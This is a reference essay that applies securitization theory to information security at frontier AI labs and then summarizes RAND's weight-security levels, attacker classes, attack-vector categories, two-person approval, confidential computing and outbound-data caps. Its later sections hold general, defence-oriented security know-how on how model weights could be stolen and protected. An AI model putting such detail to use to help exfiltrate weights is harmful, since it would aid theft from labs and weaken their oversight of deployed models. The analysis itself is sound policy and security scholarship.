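# Information Security and Securitization at Frontier AI Labs

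## Securitization theory and what an AI lab has to protect

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. Labs therefore limit who may copy it. For example, a lab might allow only a few engineers to move weights off the servers that store them, require a colleague to approve each transfer, and log both names.

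The head of a lab can describe a limit on copying model weights as ordinary business security. Banks do not let one clerk send a large payment alone, and a company that has spent a fortune on software has good reason to count the copies. A minister, or the same lab head on another day, can instead describe the limit as national defence, arguing that a hostile state is after the weights and that the country may lose its independence if it loses them. Engineers follow the same steps under either description, but the description affects what people may do next. Ordinary security has to stay within employment law, contracts and a budget, while national defence can become a reason to set those constraints aside, for instance by dismissing staff from a suspect country without a hearing.

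In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have reasons to steal from AI labs, so the case for strong protection is easy to make. It is much less clear whether labs can get that protection through routine engineering and regulation, without anyone declaring an emergency or naming an enemy.

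### Where the theory comes from

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed the theory at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and its followers are called the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short introduction, traces the theory to a dispute over what "security" should mean. Traditionalists reserved the word for military threats to the state, while a newer generation wanted to extend it to poverty, human rights and the environment.

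In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver objected to the newer generation for a different reason than the traditionalists did. He criticized its assumption that security is good and that more of it is better. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for example, had based their concept of security on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Under that definition, almost any harm to anyone is a potential security problem, so the term no longer distinguishes security problems from other problems. The word also keeps its old associations with defence and the state, so calling pollution or immigration a security issue brings those associations with it.

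Wæver instead asked what people do when they call something a security matter. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some utterances are acts. A person promises by saying "I promise", and the right person at the right ceremony names a ship by saying its name. Wæver treated "security" as a speech act of this kind. A state representative who says the word moves a development into a special area and "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

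Three years later Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a general framework in *Security* (1998), which covers the military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. Under this framework, a military matter is not always a security matter. In an interview with Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan gave the example of Denmark sending peacekeepers to Bosnia. He considered this normal politics because nobody thought Denmark's survival was at stake.

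In "information security," the word "security" mostly has what Wæver calls its everyday meaning, being safe. An engineer who encrypts a disk and labels the work "security" is not claiming that anyone's survival is at stake or asking for a special right.

### How a securitization works

Securitization starts with a securitizing actor, the person or body that declares something to be under threat. This is usually someone who already has influence, such as a minister, a general or a leading figure in business. Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be so. The head of a large AI lab or a national security official could plausibly play this part.

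The actor speaks on behalf of a referent object, the thing that is supposedly in danger and has a legitimate claim to survive. This is often the state, but according to Critical Legal Thinking it can also be a nation's identity, an industry, or a local ecosystem. A single company is a weak candidate. A lab that lost its best model to a thief might go bankrupt, but courts handle bankruptcies routinely, and governments rarely suspend laws to prevent them. Anyone who wants to securitize the theft of model weights will therefore probably have to speak for something larger than the lab, such as the country or humanity.

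The securitizing actor then claims that the threat is existential. Wæver's test is whether the development could "alter the premises for all other questions". If a state stops existing as a sovereign unit, its plans for schools and pensions no longer matter, so a threat to its sovereignty takes priority over them. Theft from a lab would meet this test if it could really let a rival state dictate terms to the lab's home country, but not if it only cost the lab a year's profit.

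So far this is only a securitizing move, which succeeds if an audience accepts it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* calls a move that the audience rejects a failed securitization. Wæver's most striking case of failure is Eastern Europe in 1989. The communist governments there had long treated unwanted change as a threat to the system's survival, and in earlier crises a new leader had restored discipline by calling for order. Their economies had performed badly and they had had little legitimacy for years, but Wæver thought neither fact explained why the collapse was so sudden. He pointed instead to the ruling elites' loss of faith. In the final crisis, nobody wanted to take the lead and call for order.

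The audience that counted in 1989 was the governing circle. A securitization does not always need the public's consent, and one concerning AI labs might need only the agreement of some officials and executives.

Acceptance of a security argument makes extraordinary measures possible, meaning actions that break or suspend rules that would normally bind the actor. Governments have used appeals to security to justify force, conscription of resources and special powers. Which measures count as extraordinary depends on the rules in force beforehand. Wæver and Buzan (2020) stress this in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, a reply to critics of the theory, quoting their 1998 book on places where secrecy or the violation of rights is the rule and needs no security argument to excuse it. "Normal politics" is whatever was treated as normal before someone argued for an exception, and it need not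 be open or democratic. Private companies routinely keep trade secrets, so a lab that refuses to publish its methods has not left normal politics by doing so. A public regulator that suddenly stopped giving reasons for its decisions would more plausibly have done so.

### From nobody's business to an emergency

*Security* places every issue on a range from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. The state does not deal with non-politicized issues, and the public does not debate them. Politicized issues are part of public policy and require government decisions and money. Securitized issues are those that someone has successfully presented as so urgent that the established rules no longer apply.

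Issues move along this range in both directions, and how far they move depends little on how many people they harm. Critical Legal Thinking compares road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill many more people each year, yet societies broadly accept them. Since September 2001, governments have cited terrorism to justify surveillance programmes, the suspension of rights, and wars.

A limit on copying weights could fall anywhere in this range. It is non-politicized while it is only a lab's internal rule, unknown to officials. It becomes politicized once a legislature debates whether every lab must have one and how much to fine those that don't. The limit can become very strict and still be only politicized, since a demanding law with inspections and a right of appeal is normal politics. It becomes securitized when people accept that the danger is too great to allow for debate, inspections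 or appeals.

Some conditions make a securitizing move more likely to succeed, though they don't guarantee it. Stritzel (2007), in a critical study of the theory, counts three such "facilitating conditions" as part of its core, alongside the speech act, the actor and the audience. The first is that the speaker follows the grammar of security, with a plot that contains an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. The second is the speaker's standing with the audience. The third concerns the alleged threat itself, since people are easier to convince of a danger when they can see tanks at the border or when the supposed enemy has attacked before.

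### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver developed these ideas by studying Cold War Europe, which made him wary of security itself. Eastern governments could treat almost any contact between their citizens and the West as dangerous, so people who wanted change had to push for it without giving the authorities a pretext to crush them. In Wæver's reading, Western détente policy reassured these governments to deprive them of such pretexts. Treating more issues as security matters would have closed more of them to debate. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!", and *Security* likewise argues that treating something as a security issue is a failure to handle it through normal politics.

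According to Wæver and Buzan, any securitization has unavoidable drawbacks: it appeals to necessity, narrows choice and shifts power to a smaller elite. In the 1995 essay Wæver gathered further objections from writers who opposed the label "environmental security". Richard Moss had warned that the label invites centralized responses from powerful state bodies, which suit an invasion better than pollution. Daniel Deudney had warned that it reinforces a habit of thinking in terms of us and them, and Wæver added that people who look for threats abroad may overlook their own contribution to the problem. Buzan also leaned towards addressing environmental damage where it arises, by making producers and consumers count its costs in their ordinary accounts, rather than giving the state emergency powers.

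One of Wæver's arguments does not carry over to AI labs. He pointed out that environmental harm is mostly unintentional, while security has traditionally concerned one will trying to override another. A thief who wants a model's weights acts deliberately, and may be working for a state, so theft fits the language of security far better than a warming climate does. But the warning about looking abroad carries over well, because a lab that thinks of theft chiefly as something a foreign power does may be slow to notice that too many of its own staff can copy the weights.

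Wæver and Buzan prefer desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary bargaining, but only "in the abstract". They accept that a concrete situation might call for securitization. The urgency it creates may justify its drawbacks. Some critics go further and say that climate change is dire enough that governments should securitize it. Other scholars have revised the theory in ways that affect how to recognise a securitization.

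### A securitized threat can be a real one

Securitization theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, and it deliberately leaves aside whether they are right. In the Canadian interview, Buzan doubted that anyone can reach an objective conclusion about security. Wæver's essay treats the security label as a political choice about how to deal with a problem, beyond any facts about it.

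A securitized threat can be real. Wæver says that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintentional, but he argues against calling them security threats. He also notes that an invaded state needs enough troops to resist, whatever its leaders say. Governments have securitized terrorism, and terrorists do kill people. Similarly, a person can believe both that foreign spies are a grave danger to AI labs and that declaring an emergency is a poor way to stop them. Calling a lab security policy "securitized" describes the rules it suspends and the argument used to justify suspending them, and the evidence about the spies has to be judged separately.

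### What a lab holds

A model's weights are the most obvious thing to steal. They are the numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of text and other data to improve the model's predictions, and their final values hold nearly everything the model has learned. Training a leading model occupies enormous numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, but the result is only a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

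A lab also has to protect its algorithmic secrets, which are the methods, settings and data choices that make its training work better than a competitor's. A rival that learned them could reach the same results with less computing and fewer failed attempts. They are harder to guard than weights in one respect, because an experienced researcher can leave with many of them memorized. The lab also has to protect models it has trained but not released. Someone who stole one would have abilities that no customer can buy, perhaps before the lab had finished testing what the model can do.

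Criminals might want any of this to sell, to hold for ransom, or to use in fraud and hacking. A competitor could save itself years of research. An intelligence service could use a stolen model in its own operations or pass it to domestic companies. Because an intelligence service can spend far more time and money on a theft than a criminal gang can, the research institute RAND grades lab security by the kind of attacker it can withstand. Any of these attackers might work through an employee.

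A lab can't cancel stolen model weights the way a bank cancels a card or an administrator changes a password, because the file works without the lab. While a lab runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, close accounts, correct faults and switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines, and the thief can train that copy further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The lab still has its original, so it may not notice the theft. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

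Some things limit the damage. A thief needs suitable chips to run a large model, and many of them to serve thousands of users. Stolen weights also become outdated, and Meta released a better successor to LLaMA for free that July. But the lab cannot take back the stolen copy, so protection has to work before the theft.

This gives anyone who wants to securitize the issue a point of no return, a part of the plot that speakers in other fields often have to argue for. It does not establish that the threat is existential. A hospital cannot recall leaked patient records either, and lawmakers have dealt with that danger through data protection rules, fines and lawsuits.

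## How to tell a security measure from a securitizing one

The Copenhagen School treats securitization as an exception, which excludes routine protection. A hospital does not securitize patient records by guarding them under data protection law, and a lab does not securitize model weights by having an ordinary rule about who may copy them.

Another group of scholars, the Paris School, disputes this. They have studied police officers, border guards and the databases these officials use, and they argue that security professionals can turn an issue into a security matter through ordinary work, without any speech about survival. If they are right, a lab cannot show that it has stayed within normal politics merely by pointing out that its security measures are routine.

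### Securitization by routine

*Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) explains the position of the Paris School. Its co-authors include Didier Bigo, the political scientist most closely associated with the school. They agree with Wæver that scholars should study how something becomes a security matter instead of looking for the right definition of security. But they think the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to what politicians say. They also want to study the habits, equipment and know-how of the people who do security work, such as police, customs officers, intelligence services and private contractors. These professionals compete for influence, and much of what they do comes from training and rivalry rather than a plan. They often present their work as the natural order of things, without speaking of emergencies.

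Tools matter a great deal in this account because each one reflects its designers' image of the threat. The European Union's databases for justice and home affairs, for instance, sort people who enter or move around the Union into categories, and they favour a style of policing based on tracing and locating the people on file. An official who uses such a database every day does not need to call anyone dangerous, because the categories already reflect a view of who is worth tracing. Balzacq and colleagues add that these databases are under constant pressure to take on new functions.

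Huysmans, in *The Politics of Insecurity* (2006), gives the example of a five-year plan announced in July 2004 by Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. The ministry promised more community support officers, electronic tagging, more fixed-penalty notices, lower asylum costs, and electronic surveillance at ports and borders aimed at terrorists and illegal immigrants. Nothing in that list described asylum seekers as a threat, and Huysmans concedes that one could read it as an inventory of the ministry's duties. But he thinks that listing asylum alongside measures against crime made it look like a policing problem, and that a plan about integration and human rights would have presented the same people differently.

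Huysmans also argues that solutions often come before problems. The forms, software and screening routines that professionals already have partly determine which problems they see. On this view, a lab that buys software built to catch spies may come to see more of its staff as possible spies, even if nobody has decided to.

The hardest case for the Copenhagen account comes from French border law. As Balzacq and colleagues described it in 2010, officials could hold refugees and unwanted migrants in "waiting zones" at airports, ports and railway stations. People in a zone were physically in France but had not legally entered it. Police could hold them for longer than ordinary criminal procedure allowed, and they had little access to judges or appeals. The zone legally extended to wherever officials took them, so someone taken to hospital was still outside the country in law. France did this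 without declaring an emergency. It used ordinary law, which routinely draws legal boundaries and categories.

The Paris account can be applied too broadly, though. Balzacq and colleagues argue that making one group more secure makes others more afraid, and can even frighten the people it is meant to protect. If that were true of every practice, a lock on a server room would count as a securitization, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. Wæver made much the same complaint about concepts of security that covered almost any harm. The Copenhagen account is also easier to use in research, because a speech has a date, a speaker and an audience. Researchers can check whether it happened and whether it worked, while it is much harder to say when a habit became a securitization.

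The Paris School's most persuasive cases, which include border databases, waiting zones and police screening, all involve sorting people into the trusted and the suspect. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights restricts an act, whoever performs it, and nothing in these cases suggests that such a rule turns anyone into a threat. The critique applies more to vetting and monitoring staff, because those measures do sort people. The distinction between a security measure and a securitizing one therefore still holds, but the test is what a measure does to the people it covers, rather than whether it is routine.

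### Computer security plus securitization

*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) applied securitization theory to computers. The 1998 book *Security* had mentioned hacking only briefly, as something the Pentagon had tried to securitize, and had treated a separate sector for it as unnecessary. That looked out of date by 2009, after President Clinton had set up a commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, President Bush had issued a national strategy for cyberspace in 2003, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre had opened in Estonia in 2008.

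Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that most computer scientists want programs with few serious bugs and systems that outsiders find hard to break into. These aims belong to computer security and usually involve no securitization by the Copenhagen criteria. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe "cyber security" as computer security plus securitization. People rarely accept emergency measures for the sake of a network, so speakers securitize it by tying its fate to that of the economy, society or the state. An American expert board did this as early as 1991, when it warned that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb.

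The article describes three ways of talking and acting that are especially prominent in this field: hypersecuritization, everyday security practices and technification.

To hypersecuritize a threat is to present it as a chain of disasters that would strike almost at once and spread from one part of society to the next. In a 1996 exercise, for example, RAND imagined Russians looting Western banks by computer, viruses causing plane and train crashes, power failures at airbases, and manipulated stock markets. Buzan coined the term for a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition, because an analyst who calls a threat exaggerated is claiming to know its real size.

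People who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, but people who warned of cyber catastrophe had no comparable event, so they borrowed one and spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". The lack of a precedent makes the warnings easy to dismiss but also hard to refute, since nobody can prove that the disaster will not happen, and ignoring the warning could do great harm. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* draws on military history and disaster sociology to argue that stories in which failing infrastructure brings down a whole society are unrealistic and encourage policies of control, militarization and centralization. Past disasters are an imperfect guide to attackers with new tools, but the point about policy does not depend on the forecast, because a government that plans for sudden collapse has a reason to centralize whether or not the collapse comes.

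Everyday security practices draw on what ordinary people have experienced. Someone whose credit card a thief has used online will find it easier to believe that foreign hackers could empty a bank. Authorities also use such experiences to recruit people as helpers. The 2003 American strategy told citizens to secure their own part of cyberspace, and FBI officials suggested driving licences for computer owners. The helper can quickly become a suspect, however, because a careless person's infected computer can be used against everyone else. An employee who clicks on a fake email at an AI lab is in the same position. (Bigo and Huysmans use similar words for something else, the daily work of security professionals.)

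Thierry Balzacq wrote in 2005 that successful securitization depends heavily on whether the speaker can identify with the audience's "feelings, needs, and interests". He also thought context mattered, so the same words might fail in a quiet year and succeed after an attack. Which audience a lab has to convince matters a good deal. Staff may accept a new rule because they have all seen fake emails, while a minister may care only about a rival state, and a judge may ask for evidence that neither the staff nor the minister has seen.

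### When experts take over

Technification means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve. Hansen and Nissenbaum regard it, like securitization, as an act that changes how people deal with the issue. It gives authority to people with the right training and rests on the assumption that the technology serves a goal nobody could reasonably oppose. The public usually lacks the knowledge to object, and military and commercial secrecy hides much of the evidence.

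Experts know more about encryption than voters or ministers do, so there is little harm in letting them choose an encryption method. Problems arise when a technical decision is also a decision about people. Whether a lab should read its employees' private messages depends partly on what software can detect, but also on privacy, trust and who is harmed by mistakes. A security team that considers only the technical question may settle the others without debate.

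Technification can also support a securitization. A minister who justifies a policy by naming an enemy invites people to ask what the government is doing in the name of security. The same policy is harder to challenge when an engineer presents it as a technical necessity, because the engineer appears to stand outside politics. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as making "a double move out of the political realm", one into emergency and one into expertise.

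This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep lab security out of emergency politics by treating it as routine engineering. An issue can pass from generals to engineers with no more public debate than before. The article therefore warns against confusing technification with desecuritization, which requires that people be able to contest the policy. Engineering can remove the need for a declared emergency, but someone outside the engineering team still has to be able to ask what the controls are for and whom they burden.

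### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 Estonian authorities moved a memorial to Soviet soldiers of the Second World War from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many ethnic Estonians saw the memorial as a remnant of occupation, while many in the Russian minority saw its removal as a threat to their standing in the country. Police arrested 1,300 people during the protests, about 100 people were hurt, and one died. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that the sites stopped working. They targeted the websites of the president, parliament, government agencies, news media and the two largest banks, and someone posted a fake apology in the prime minister's name.

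Hansen and Nissenbaum find all three of their patterns in what followed. The defence minister spoke of a national security situation, and a government IT consultant said the attackers were trying to send the country back to the Stone Age. The attacks fell far short of the disasters in the RAND exercise, but people who had heard about such disasters for years could treat the attacks as a first taste of them. Estonians could not bank online or read the news, which reminded foreigners how much they relied on the same services. Newspapers quoted computer experts who said that attacks had come from about 50 countries and that up to a quarter of the world's computers were infected.

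The securitizing move persuaded some audiences but not others. *The New York Times* called the cyberattacks on Estonia the first real war in cyberspace. Estonia's NATO allies did not agree that it had suffered a military attack, so they did not invoke Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defence. Estonian officials said they had traced some of the traffic to addresses in the Russian presidential administration, but Russia answered that hackers could have misused those addresses, and nobody found generally accepted proof that the Russian government was responsible. The attackers had also left electricity, traffic control and other critical systems alone, and the *Daily Mail* remarked that nobody in Estonia had died.

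NATO sent experts. Over the following year it adopted a cyber defence policy, created an authority to manage it, and backed the new research centre in Tallinn. One Estonian official's use of the word "terrorism" helped push the Russian minority's grievances out of the international coverage, leaving a technical job of defending systems and tracing culprits.

One case cannot show how common these patterns are. The authors chose Estonia partly because people were already calling it the first cyber war. They relied largely on British and American newspapers and admit that their material has a Western bias. The case is better evidence that a securitizing move can partly succeed. The language of war spread widely, but the main result inside NATO was a policy, an office and a research centre, none of which required the allies to suspend their ordinary rules.

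### Risk as a third category

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) calls policy of this kind riskification. Some scholars had suggested that risk was becoming the new security, with governments making exceptional measures permanent and using them against dangers that were only hypothetical, or not existential. Corry agreed that this would be a momentous change, but argued that riskification, or treating something as a risk, is a different act from securitizing it and has its own logic.

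In this scheme, a threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an intelligence service trying to steal a particular file. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a storage system from which hundreds of people can copy that file. Governments and companies try to defeat or block a threat. They respond to a risk with precautions and lasting changes that make them less vulnerable to any attacker. A lab that spends three years reducing the number of people with access to its weights is managing a risk, and it can do so without deciding which country it fears most.

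Riskification lies between ordinary politics and emergency. It can justify costly precautions before any harm has occurred, which ordinary budgeting often fails to do, and it does not require anyone to identify an enemy. Its weakness is that some vulnerability always remains, so precautions can pile up for years without anyone having to declare that the danger has passed.

Real policies also mix the two. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a study of climate politics, starts from the puzzle that people describe climate change in apocalyptic terms, yet governments rarely respond with exceptional measures. They mostly produce piecemeal, technocratic policies typical of risk management. The study concludes that security language and risk management practices can work together. The tone of a speech, whether frightening or calm, is therefore weak evidence about the measure that follows it.

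### Five signs

None of these writers provides a checklist for deciding whether a measure is securitized. The following five signs are this reference's own synthesis of their work.

1. A survival claim. Someone justifies the measure by saying that a state, a people or humanity may not survive without it. This comes from the core of the Copenhagen theory, and Hansen and Nissenbaum show how speakers get there by tying a machine to a community. Lost profits don't count.

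2. A named enemy. The measure, or the argument for it, picks out a hostile state or a category of people, where it could have picked out a harmful act. The Copenhagen School took its idea of security from national defence, which involves confronting enemies and also constructing them. The Paris School adds that officials can do this quietly, on paper. In an article in *Foucault Studies*, Bigo describes how suspicion of whole categories of people produces official "lists of persons of interest".

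3. A suspended rule. The measure sets aside a rule that would otherwise bind the people who impose it. The philosopher of security Rita Floyd, in the *Symposium introduction* to a debate on the ethics of securitization, similarly concentrates on measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable. The French waiting zones show why it is not enough to ask whether a measure is legal. A law that takes away one group's access to a judge, while everybody else keeps it, should count even if a parliament passed it in the usual way.

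4. A closed decision. The people affected cannot learn the reasons, argue with them or appeal. The Copenhagen School expects this in an emergency, when there is supposedly no time for debate, and technification produces it without one. Keeping the details of an alarm system secret does not close a decision, but refusing to say who decides, or on what grounds, does.

5. No review or end date. Nobody has to justify the measure again. Corry's opponents feared that exceptions would become permanent, and Balzacq and colleagues argue that when soldiers join the fight against terrorism at home, the arrangement does not simply disappear once the crisis is over, because the agencies have reorganized around it. A permanent rule can still be ordinary politics if someone has to defend it at regular intervals.

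A suspended rule carries more weight than the other signs, because without one there is at most a securitizing move. In 2001, for example, a British high court judge ruled that it was unlawful to fine lorry drivers £2,000 for every stowaway found in their vehicles. Huysmans quotes a Home Office spokesperson's reply that people who brought in clandestine immigrants "placed this nation at risk". This came close to a survival claim and pointed at a category of people. But the spokesperson also said that the government would have to find another method if it lost on appeal. The ministry was angry with the court but still expected to obey it, so no rule was suspended.

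Finding all five signs does not prove that a measure is wrong, or that the attempt to securitize succeeded.

### One rule, written twice

Suppose a lab wants two people to approve every copy of its weights. It could send its staff this notice:

> Nobody may copy model weights off the storage servers until two colleagues have approved the request. Anyone whose work requires it can apply to become an approver. The security team gives written reasons for every refusal, and a manager outside the team hears appeals. We have this rule because we cannot recall a file once someone has copied it. The rule expires after twelve months unless the security team and staff representatives renew it.

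Or it could send this one:

> The survival of our country depends on keeping these weights from State X. From today, nobody may copy them off the storage servers until two colleagues approve the request. Citizens of State X may not request or approve a copy, and the company's grievance procedure does not apply to decisions under this rule. The head of security decides whom else to exclude and will not give reasons. The rule stays in force as long as State X threatens us.

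The first notice has none of the five signs and the second has all of them. Yet the lab could enforce the approval step with the same software in both cases, and the step would be equally hard to pass for a thief with one stolen password. The second notice is securitizing because of the reason the lab gives, the people it excludes and the remedies it removes, not because of the approval step.

The first notice could be franker without becoming securitized. The lab could add that foreign intelligence services have tried to steal from technology companies, and even name one. The notice would then show the second sign, but little would change for the staff as long as the rule applied equally to everyone and the appeals continued. The second notice would probably need outside help, because a company can suspend its own grievance procedure but cannot exempt itself from employment law. A dismissed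 or excluded employee could still go to court unless the government intervened. If enough engineers refused to work under the notice, the securitizing move would fail inside the company, whatever officials thought of it.

### A case the signs cannot settle

Now suppose the lab buys software that watches how people with access to the weights use their computers and gives each of them a risk score. Employment contracts allow this. Anyone with a high score loses access for two weeks while the security team investigates. A committee of engineers reviews the software every year. The lab keeps the scoring method secret because a thief who understood it could avoid detection. Nobody has mentioned survival or a foreign state.

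After a year, employees notice that the score rises when someone logs in at odd hours or from abroad. People who visit family overseas do both, and most of those who have lost access come from the same few countries.

Three of the signs are clearly absent: the lab has made no survival claim, has suspended no rule, and reviews the software regularly. The other two are hard to judge. The lab has named no enemy, but its software may carry an image of one, in the way Balzacq and colleagues describe. The secrecy has a sensible purpose, but employees cannot challenge a score whose basis they don't know, and only engineers review it.

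A follower of the Copenhagen School could call this just a badly run workplace policy, while a follower of the Paris School could call it a securitization that needed no speech. More facts would help, such as how often the software is wrong and whether the people it flags get a hearing, but they would not end the disagreement. The two schools differ on whether a pattern that nobody announced, and perhaps nobody intended, can amount to treating a group as the enemy. Meanwhile, the lab could let someone outside the security team examine the scoring method in confidence and hear complaints from those who lost access. This would open the decision to review and challenge without telling a thief how to beat the software.

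## How model weights are protected, level by level

A lab that requires approval for every copy of its weights still has to decide how hard the approval system should be to defeat, which depends on who might attack it. The lab needs very different defences against an intelligence service with a thousand staff than against a teenager with a stolen password, and preparing only for the teenager costs far less.

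*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) offers a scale for making this choice. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways an attacker might reach the weights, and described a set of defences to match each class. The report focuses on what labs can do themselves and leaves out the help governments could give.

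### Attackers sorted by capacity

RAND calls its classes "operational capacity" categories, or OC1 to OC5. They depend on the people, time and money behind a single operation, and on the infrastructure and access the attacker already has.

| Class | Rough upper limit for one operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One capable person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
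| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

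The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and they describe operations more than organizations. An intelligence service that sends the same fake email to ten thousand companies is running a low-budget operation, even if it is capable of more.

None of the classes is defined by country. A lab can therefore plan to withstand an attack by a hundred skilled people with ten million dollars, and hire testers to imitate them, without deciding which government might send them. In Corry's terms, the lab is managing a risk, and there is no named enemy, which is one of the five signs of securitization.

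This neutrality has limits. RAND cites national security, as well as the company's property, as a reason to protect weights. Few governments could mount an operation in the top class, and specialists can guess which ones. Their identity makes little difference to the engineering, since an encrypted server resists every state's hackers equally well. It matters more for personnel security, because a government may be able to pressure employees whose families live in its territory.

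### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Attackers may run their own code on the lab's machines, steal credentials, undermine the system that checks them, or bypass the main defences. They may exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems, find unusual routes into data or networks, or enter the building. They may tamper with equipment before the lab receives it, or recruit, deceive or threaten the lab's staff.

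For this list, the researchers looked for evidence that someone had already used each method in a real attack, whereas the 1996 RAND exercise imagined crashing planes and looted banks. They made exceptions for methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and for a few advanced ones that several experts said states had used in secret, a claim outsiders cannot check.

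The experts then estimated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. RAND published rounded averages of these estimates, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The scores therefore reflect expert judgement rather than measured success rates.

Each security level combines technical, physical and personnel measures because an attacker needs only one method that works. A lab that spends its whole security budget on encryption can still lose its weights through a bribed technician or a compromised supplier. If a lab meets most but not all of a level's requirements, the attackers that level is meant to stop may choose the route the lab left open.

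### What each level adds

At SL1 and SL2, a lab protects its weights much as it protects any other valuable file. SL1 is roughly what a careful small business does. It updates its software, requires decent passwords and limits its systems to known users. SL2 is good corporate practice, with two-factor login, encrypted storage, managed work computers, staff training and regular security tests by outsiders.

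At SL3, the lab gathers the copies of the weights on a small number of monitored servers, reduces the number of people who can access them, and makes everyone else work through narrow interfaces. It also sets up a programme against insider risk and hires more skilled testers. OC3 includes disgruntled employees, so a lab at this level cannot trust everyone already inside its network.

SL4 has to withstand attackers who can exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Some of these attackers will get into parts of the network, so the lab keeps the weights encrypted even while its processors use them. It also examines its suppliers more closely and guards its buildings against break-ins and planted devices.

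SL5 adds completely isolated networks and hardware designed to run a model without releasing its weights. RAND describes a system at each of the first four levels as likely to stop most attacks of the matching class, but says only that this claim would be plausible for a system at SL5.

Isolating a model from outside networks conflicts with selling access to it. RAND notes that customers normally reach models over the internet and expect them to be available at all times. A lab can keep an unreleased research model on a network with no outside connection, so the top level may become practical for unreleased models well before it does for commercial ones.

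### Fewer copies and fewer people

Central storage works because most people who use a model never need the file containing its weights. A researcher can test the model by sending it text and receiving text back. An engineer can adjust it by sending instructions to the server, which makes the change and reports the result. RAND recommends such interfaces because they let people work with the weights without being able to copy them.

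An incident in April 2026 shows the difference between using a model and copying it. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The intruders could query the models but did not reach the weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route.

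A lab can enforce two-person approval through software, so that a thief with one stolen password cannot transfer the weights. An engineer who needs to move the weights submits a request, a colleague confirms it with a separate hardware key, and the storage system issues a permission that covers one transfer and soon expires.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people can copy the weights, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing them or losing control of an account to a thief. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 18 per cent. Cutting the list to 20 people lowers it to about 2 per cent. If copying the weights also requires two of those 20 people, the chance that at least two of them fail in the same year is about one in 5,000.

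That last figure assumes that one person's failure does not make another's more likely. But a spy who has recruited one engineer will ask about the engineer's colleagues, and one convincing fake email may fool several people. Someone who takes over the approval software may not need to recruit or fool anyone. Two-person approval therefore works best against a lone employee or a single stolen account, and less well against a patient organization.

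### Encrypting weights while a model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it sits on a disk or travels across a network. To run the model, the server normally decrypts the weights into its memory, where an administrator or an intruder with enough control can read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read, and encrypts the data there.

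Before the weights arrive, the processor records which program is running in the protected area and signs the record with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. A separate server checks the record against a list of approved programs and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the program is on it. If an intruder substitutes a program that copies the weights, the record changes and the server doesn't release the key.

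The lab then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved program. A flaw in that program could still expose the weights. Academic researchers have also defeated several of these schemes by tapping the connections between a processor and its memory. This attack usually requires physical access to the machine, so a lab that uses these schemes still needs guards and locked cages at its data centres.

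### Capping outbound data

A model's size also helps the defender. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so secretly copying one is easier to notice or block than stealing a short document. A lab can add to this advantage by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights.

If a thief can send out 100 kilobytes per second without anyone noticing, copying the same one-terabyte model takes 10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>5</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

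| Unnoticed outflow | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 kB per second | About 3 years |
| 100 kB per second | About 116 days |
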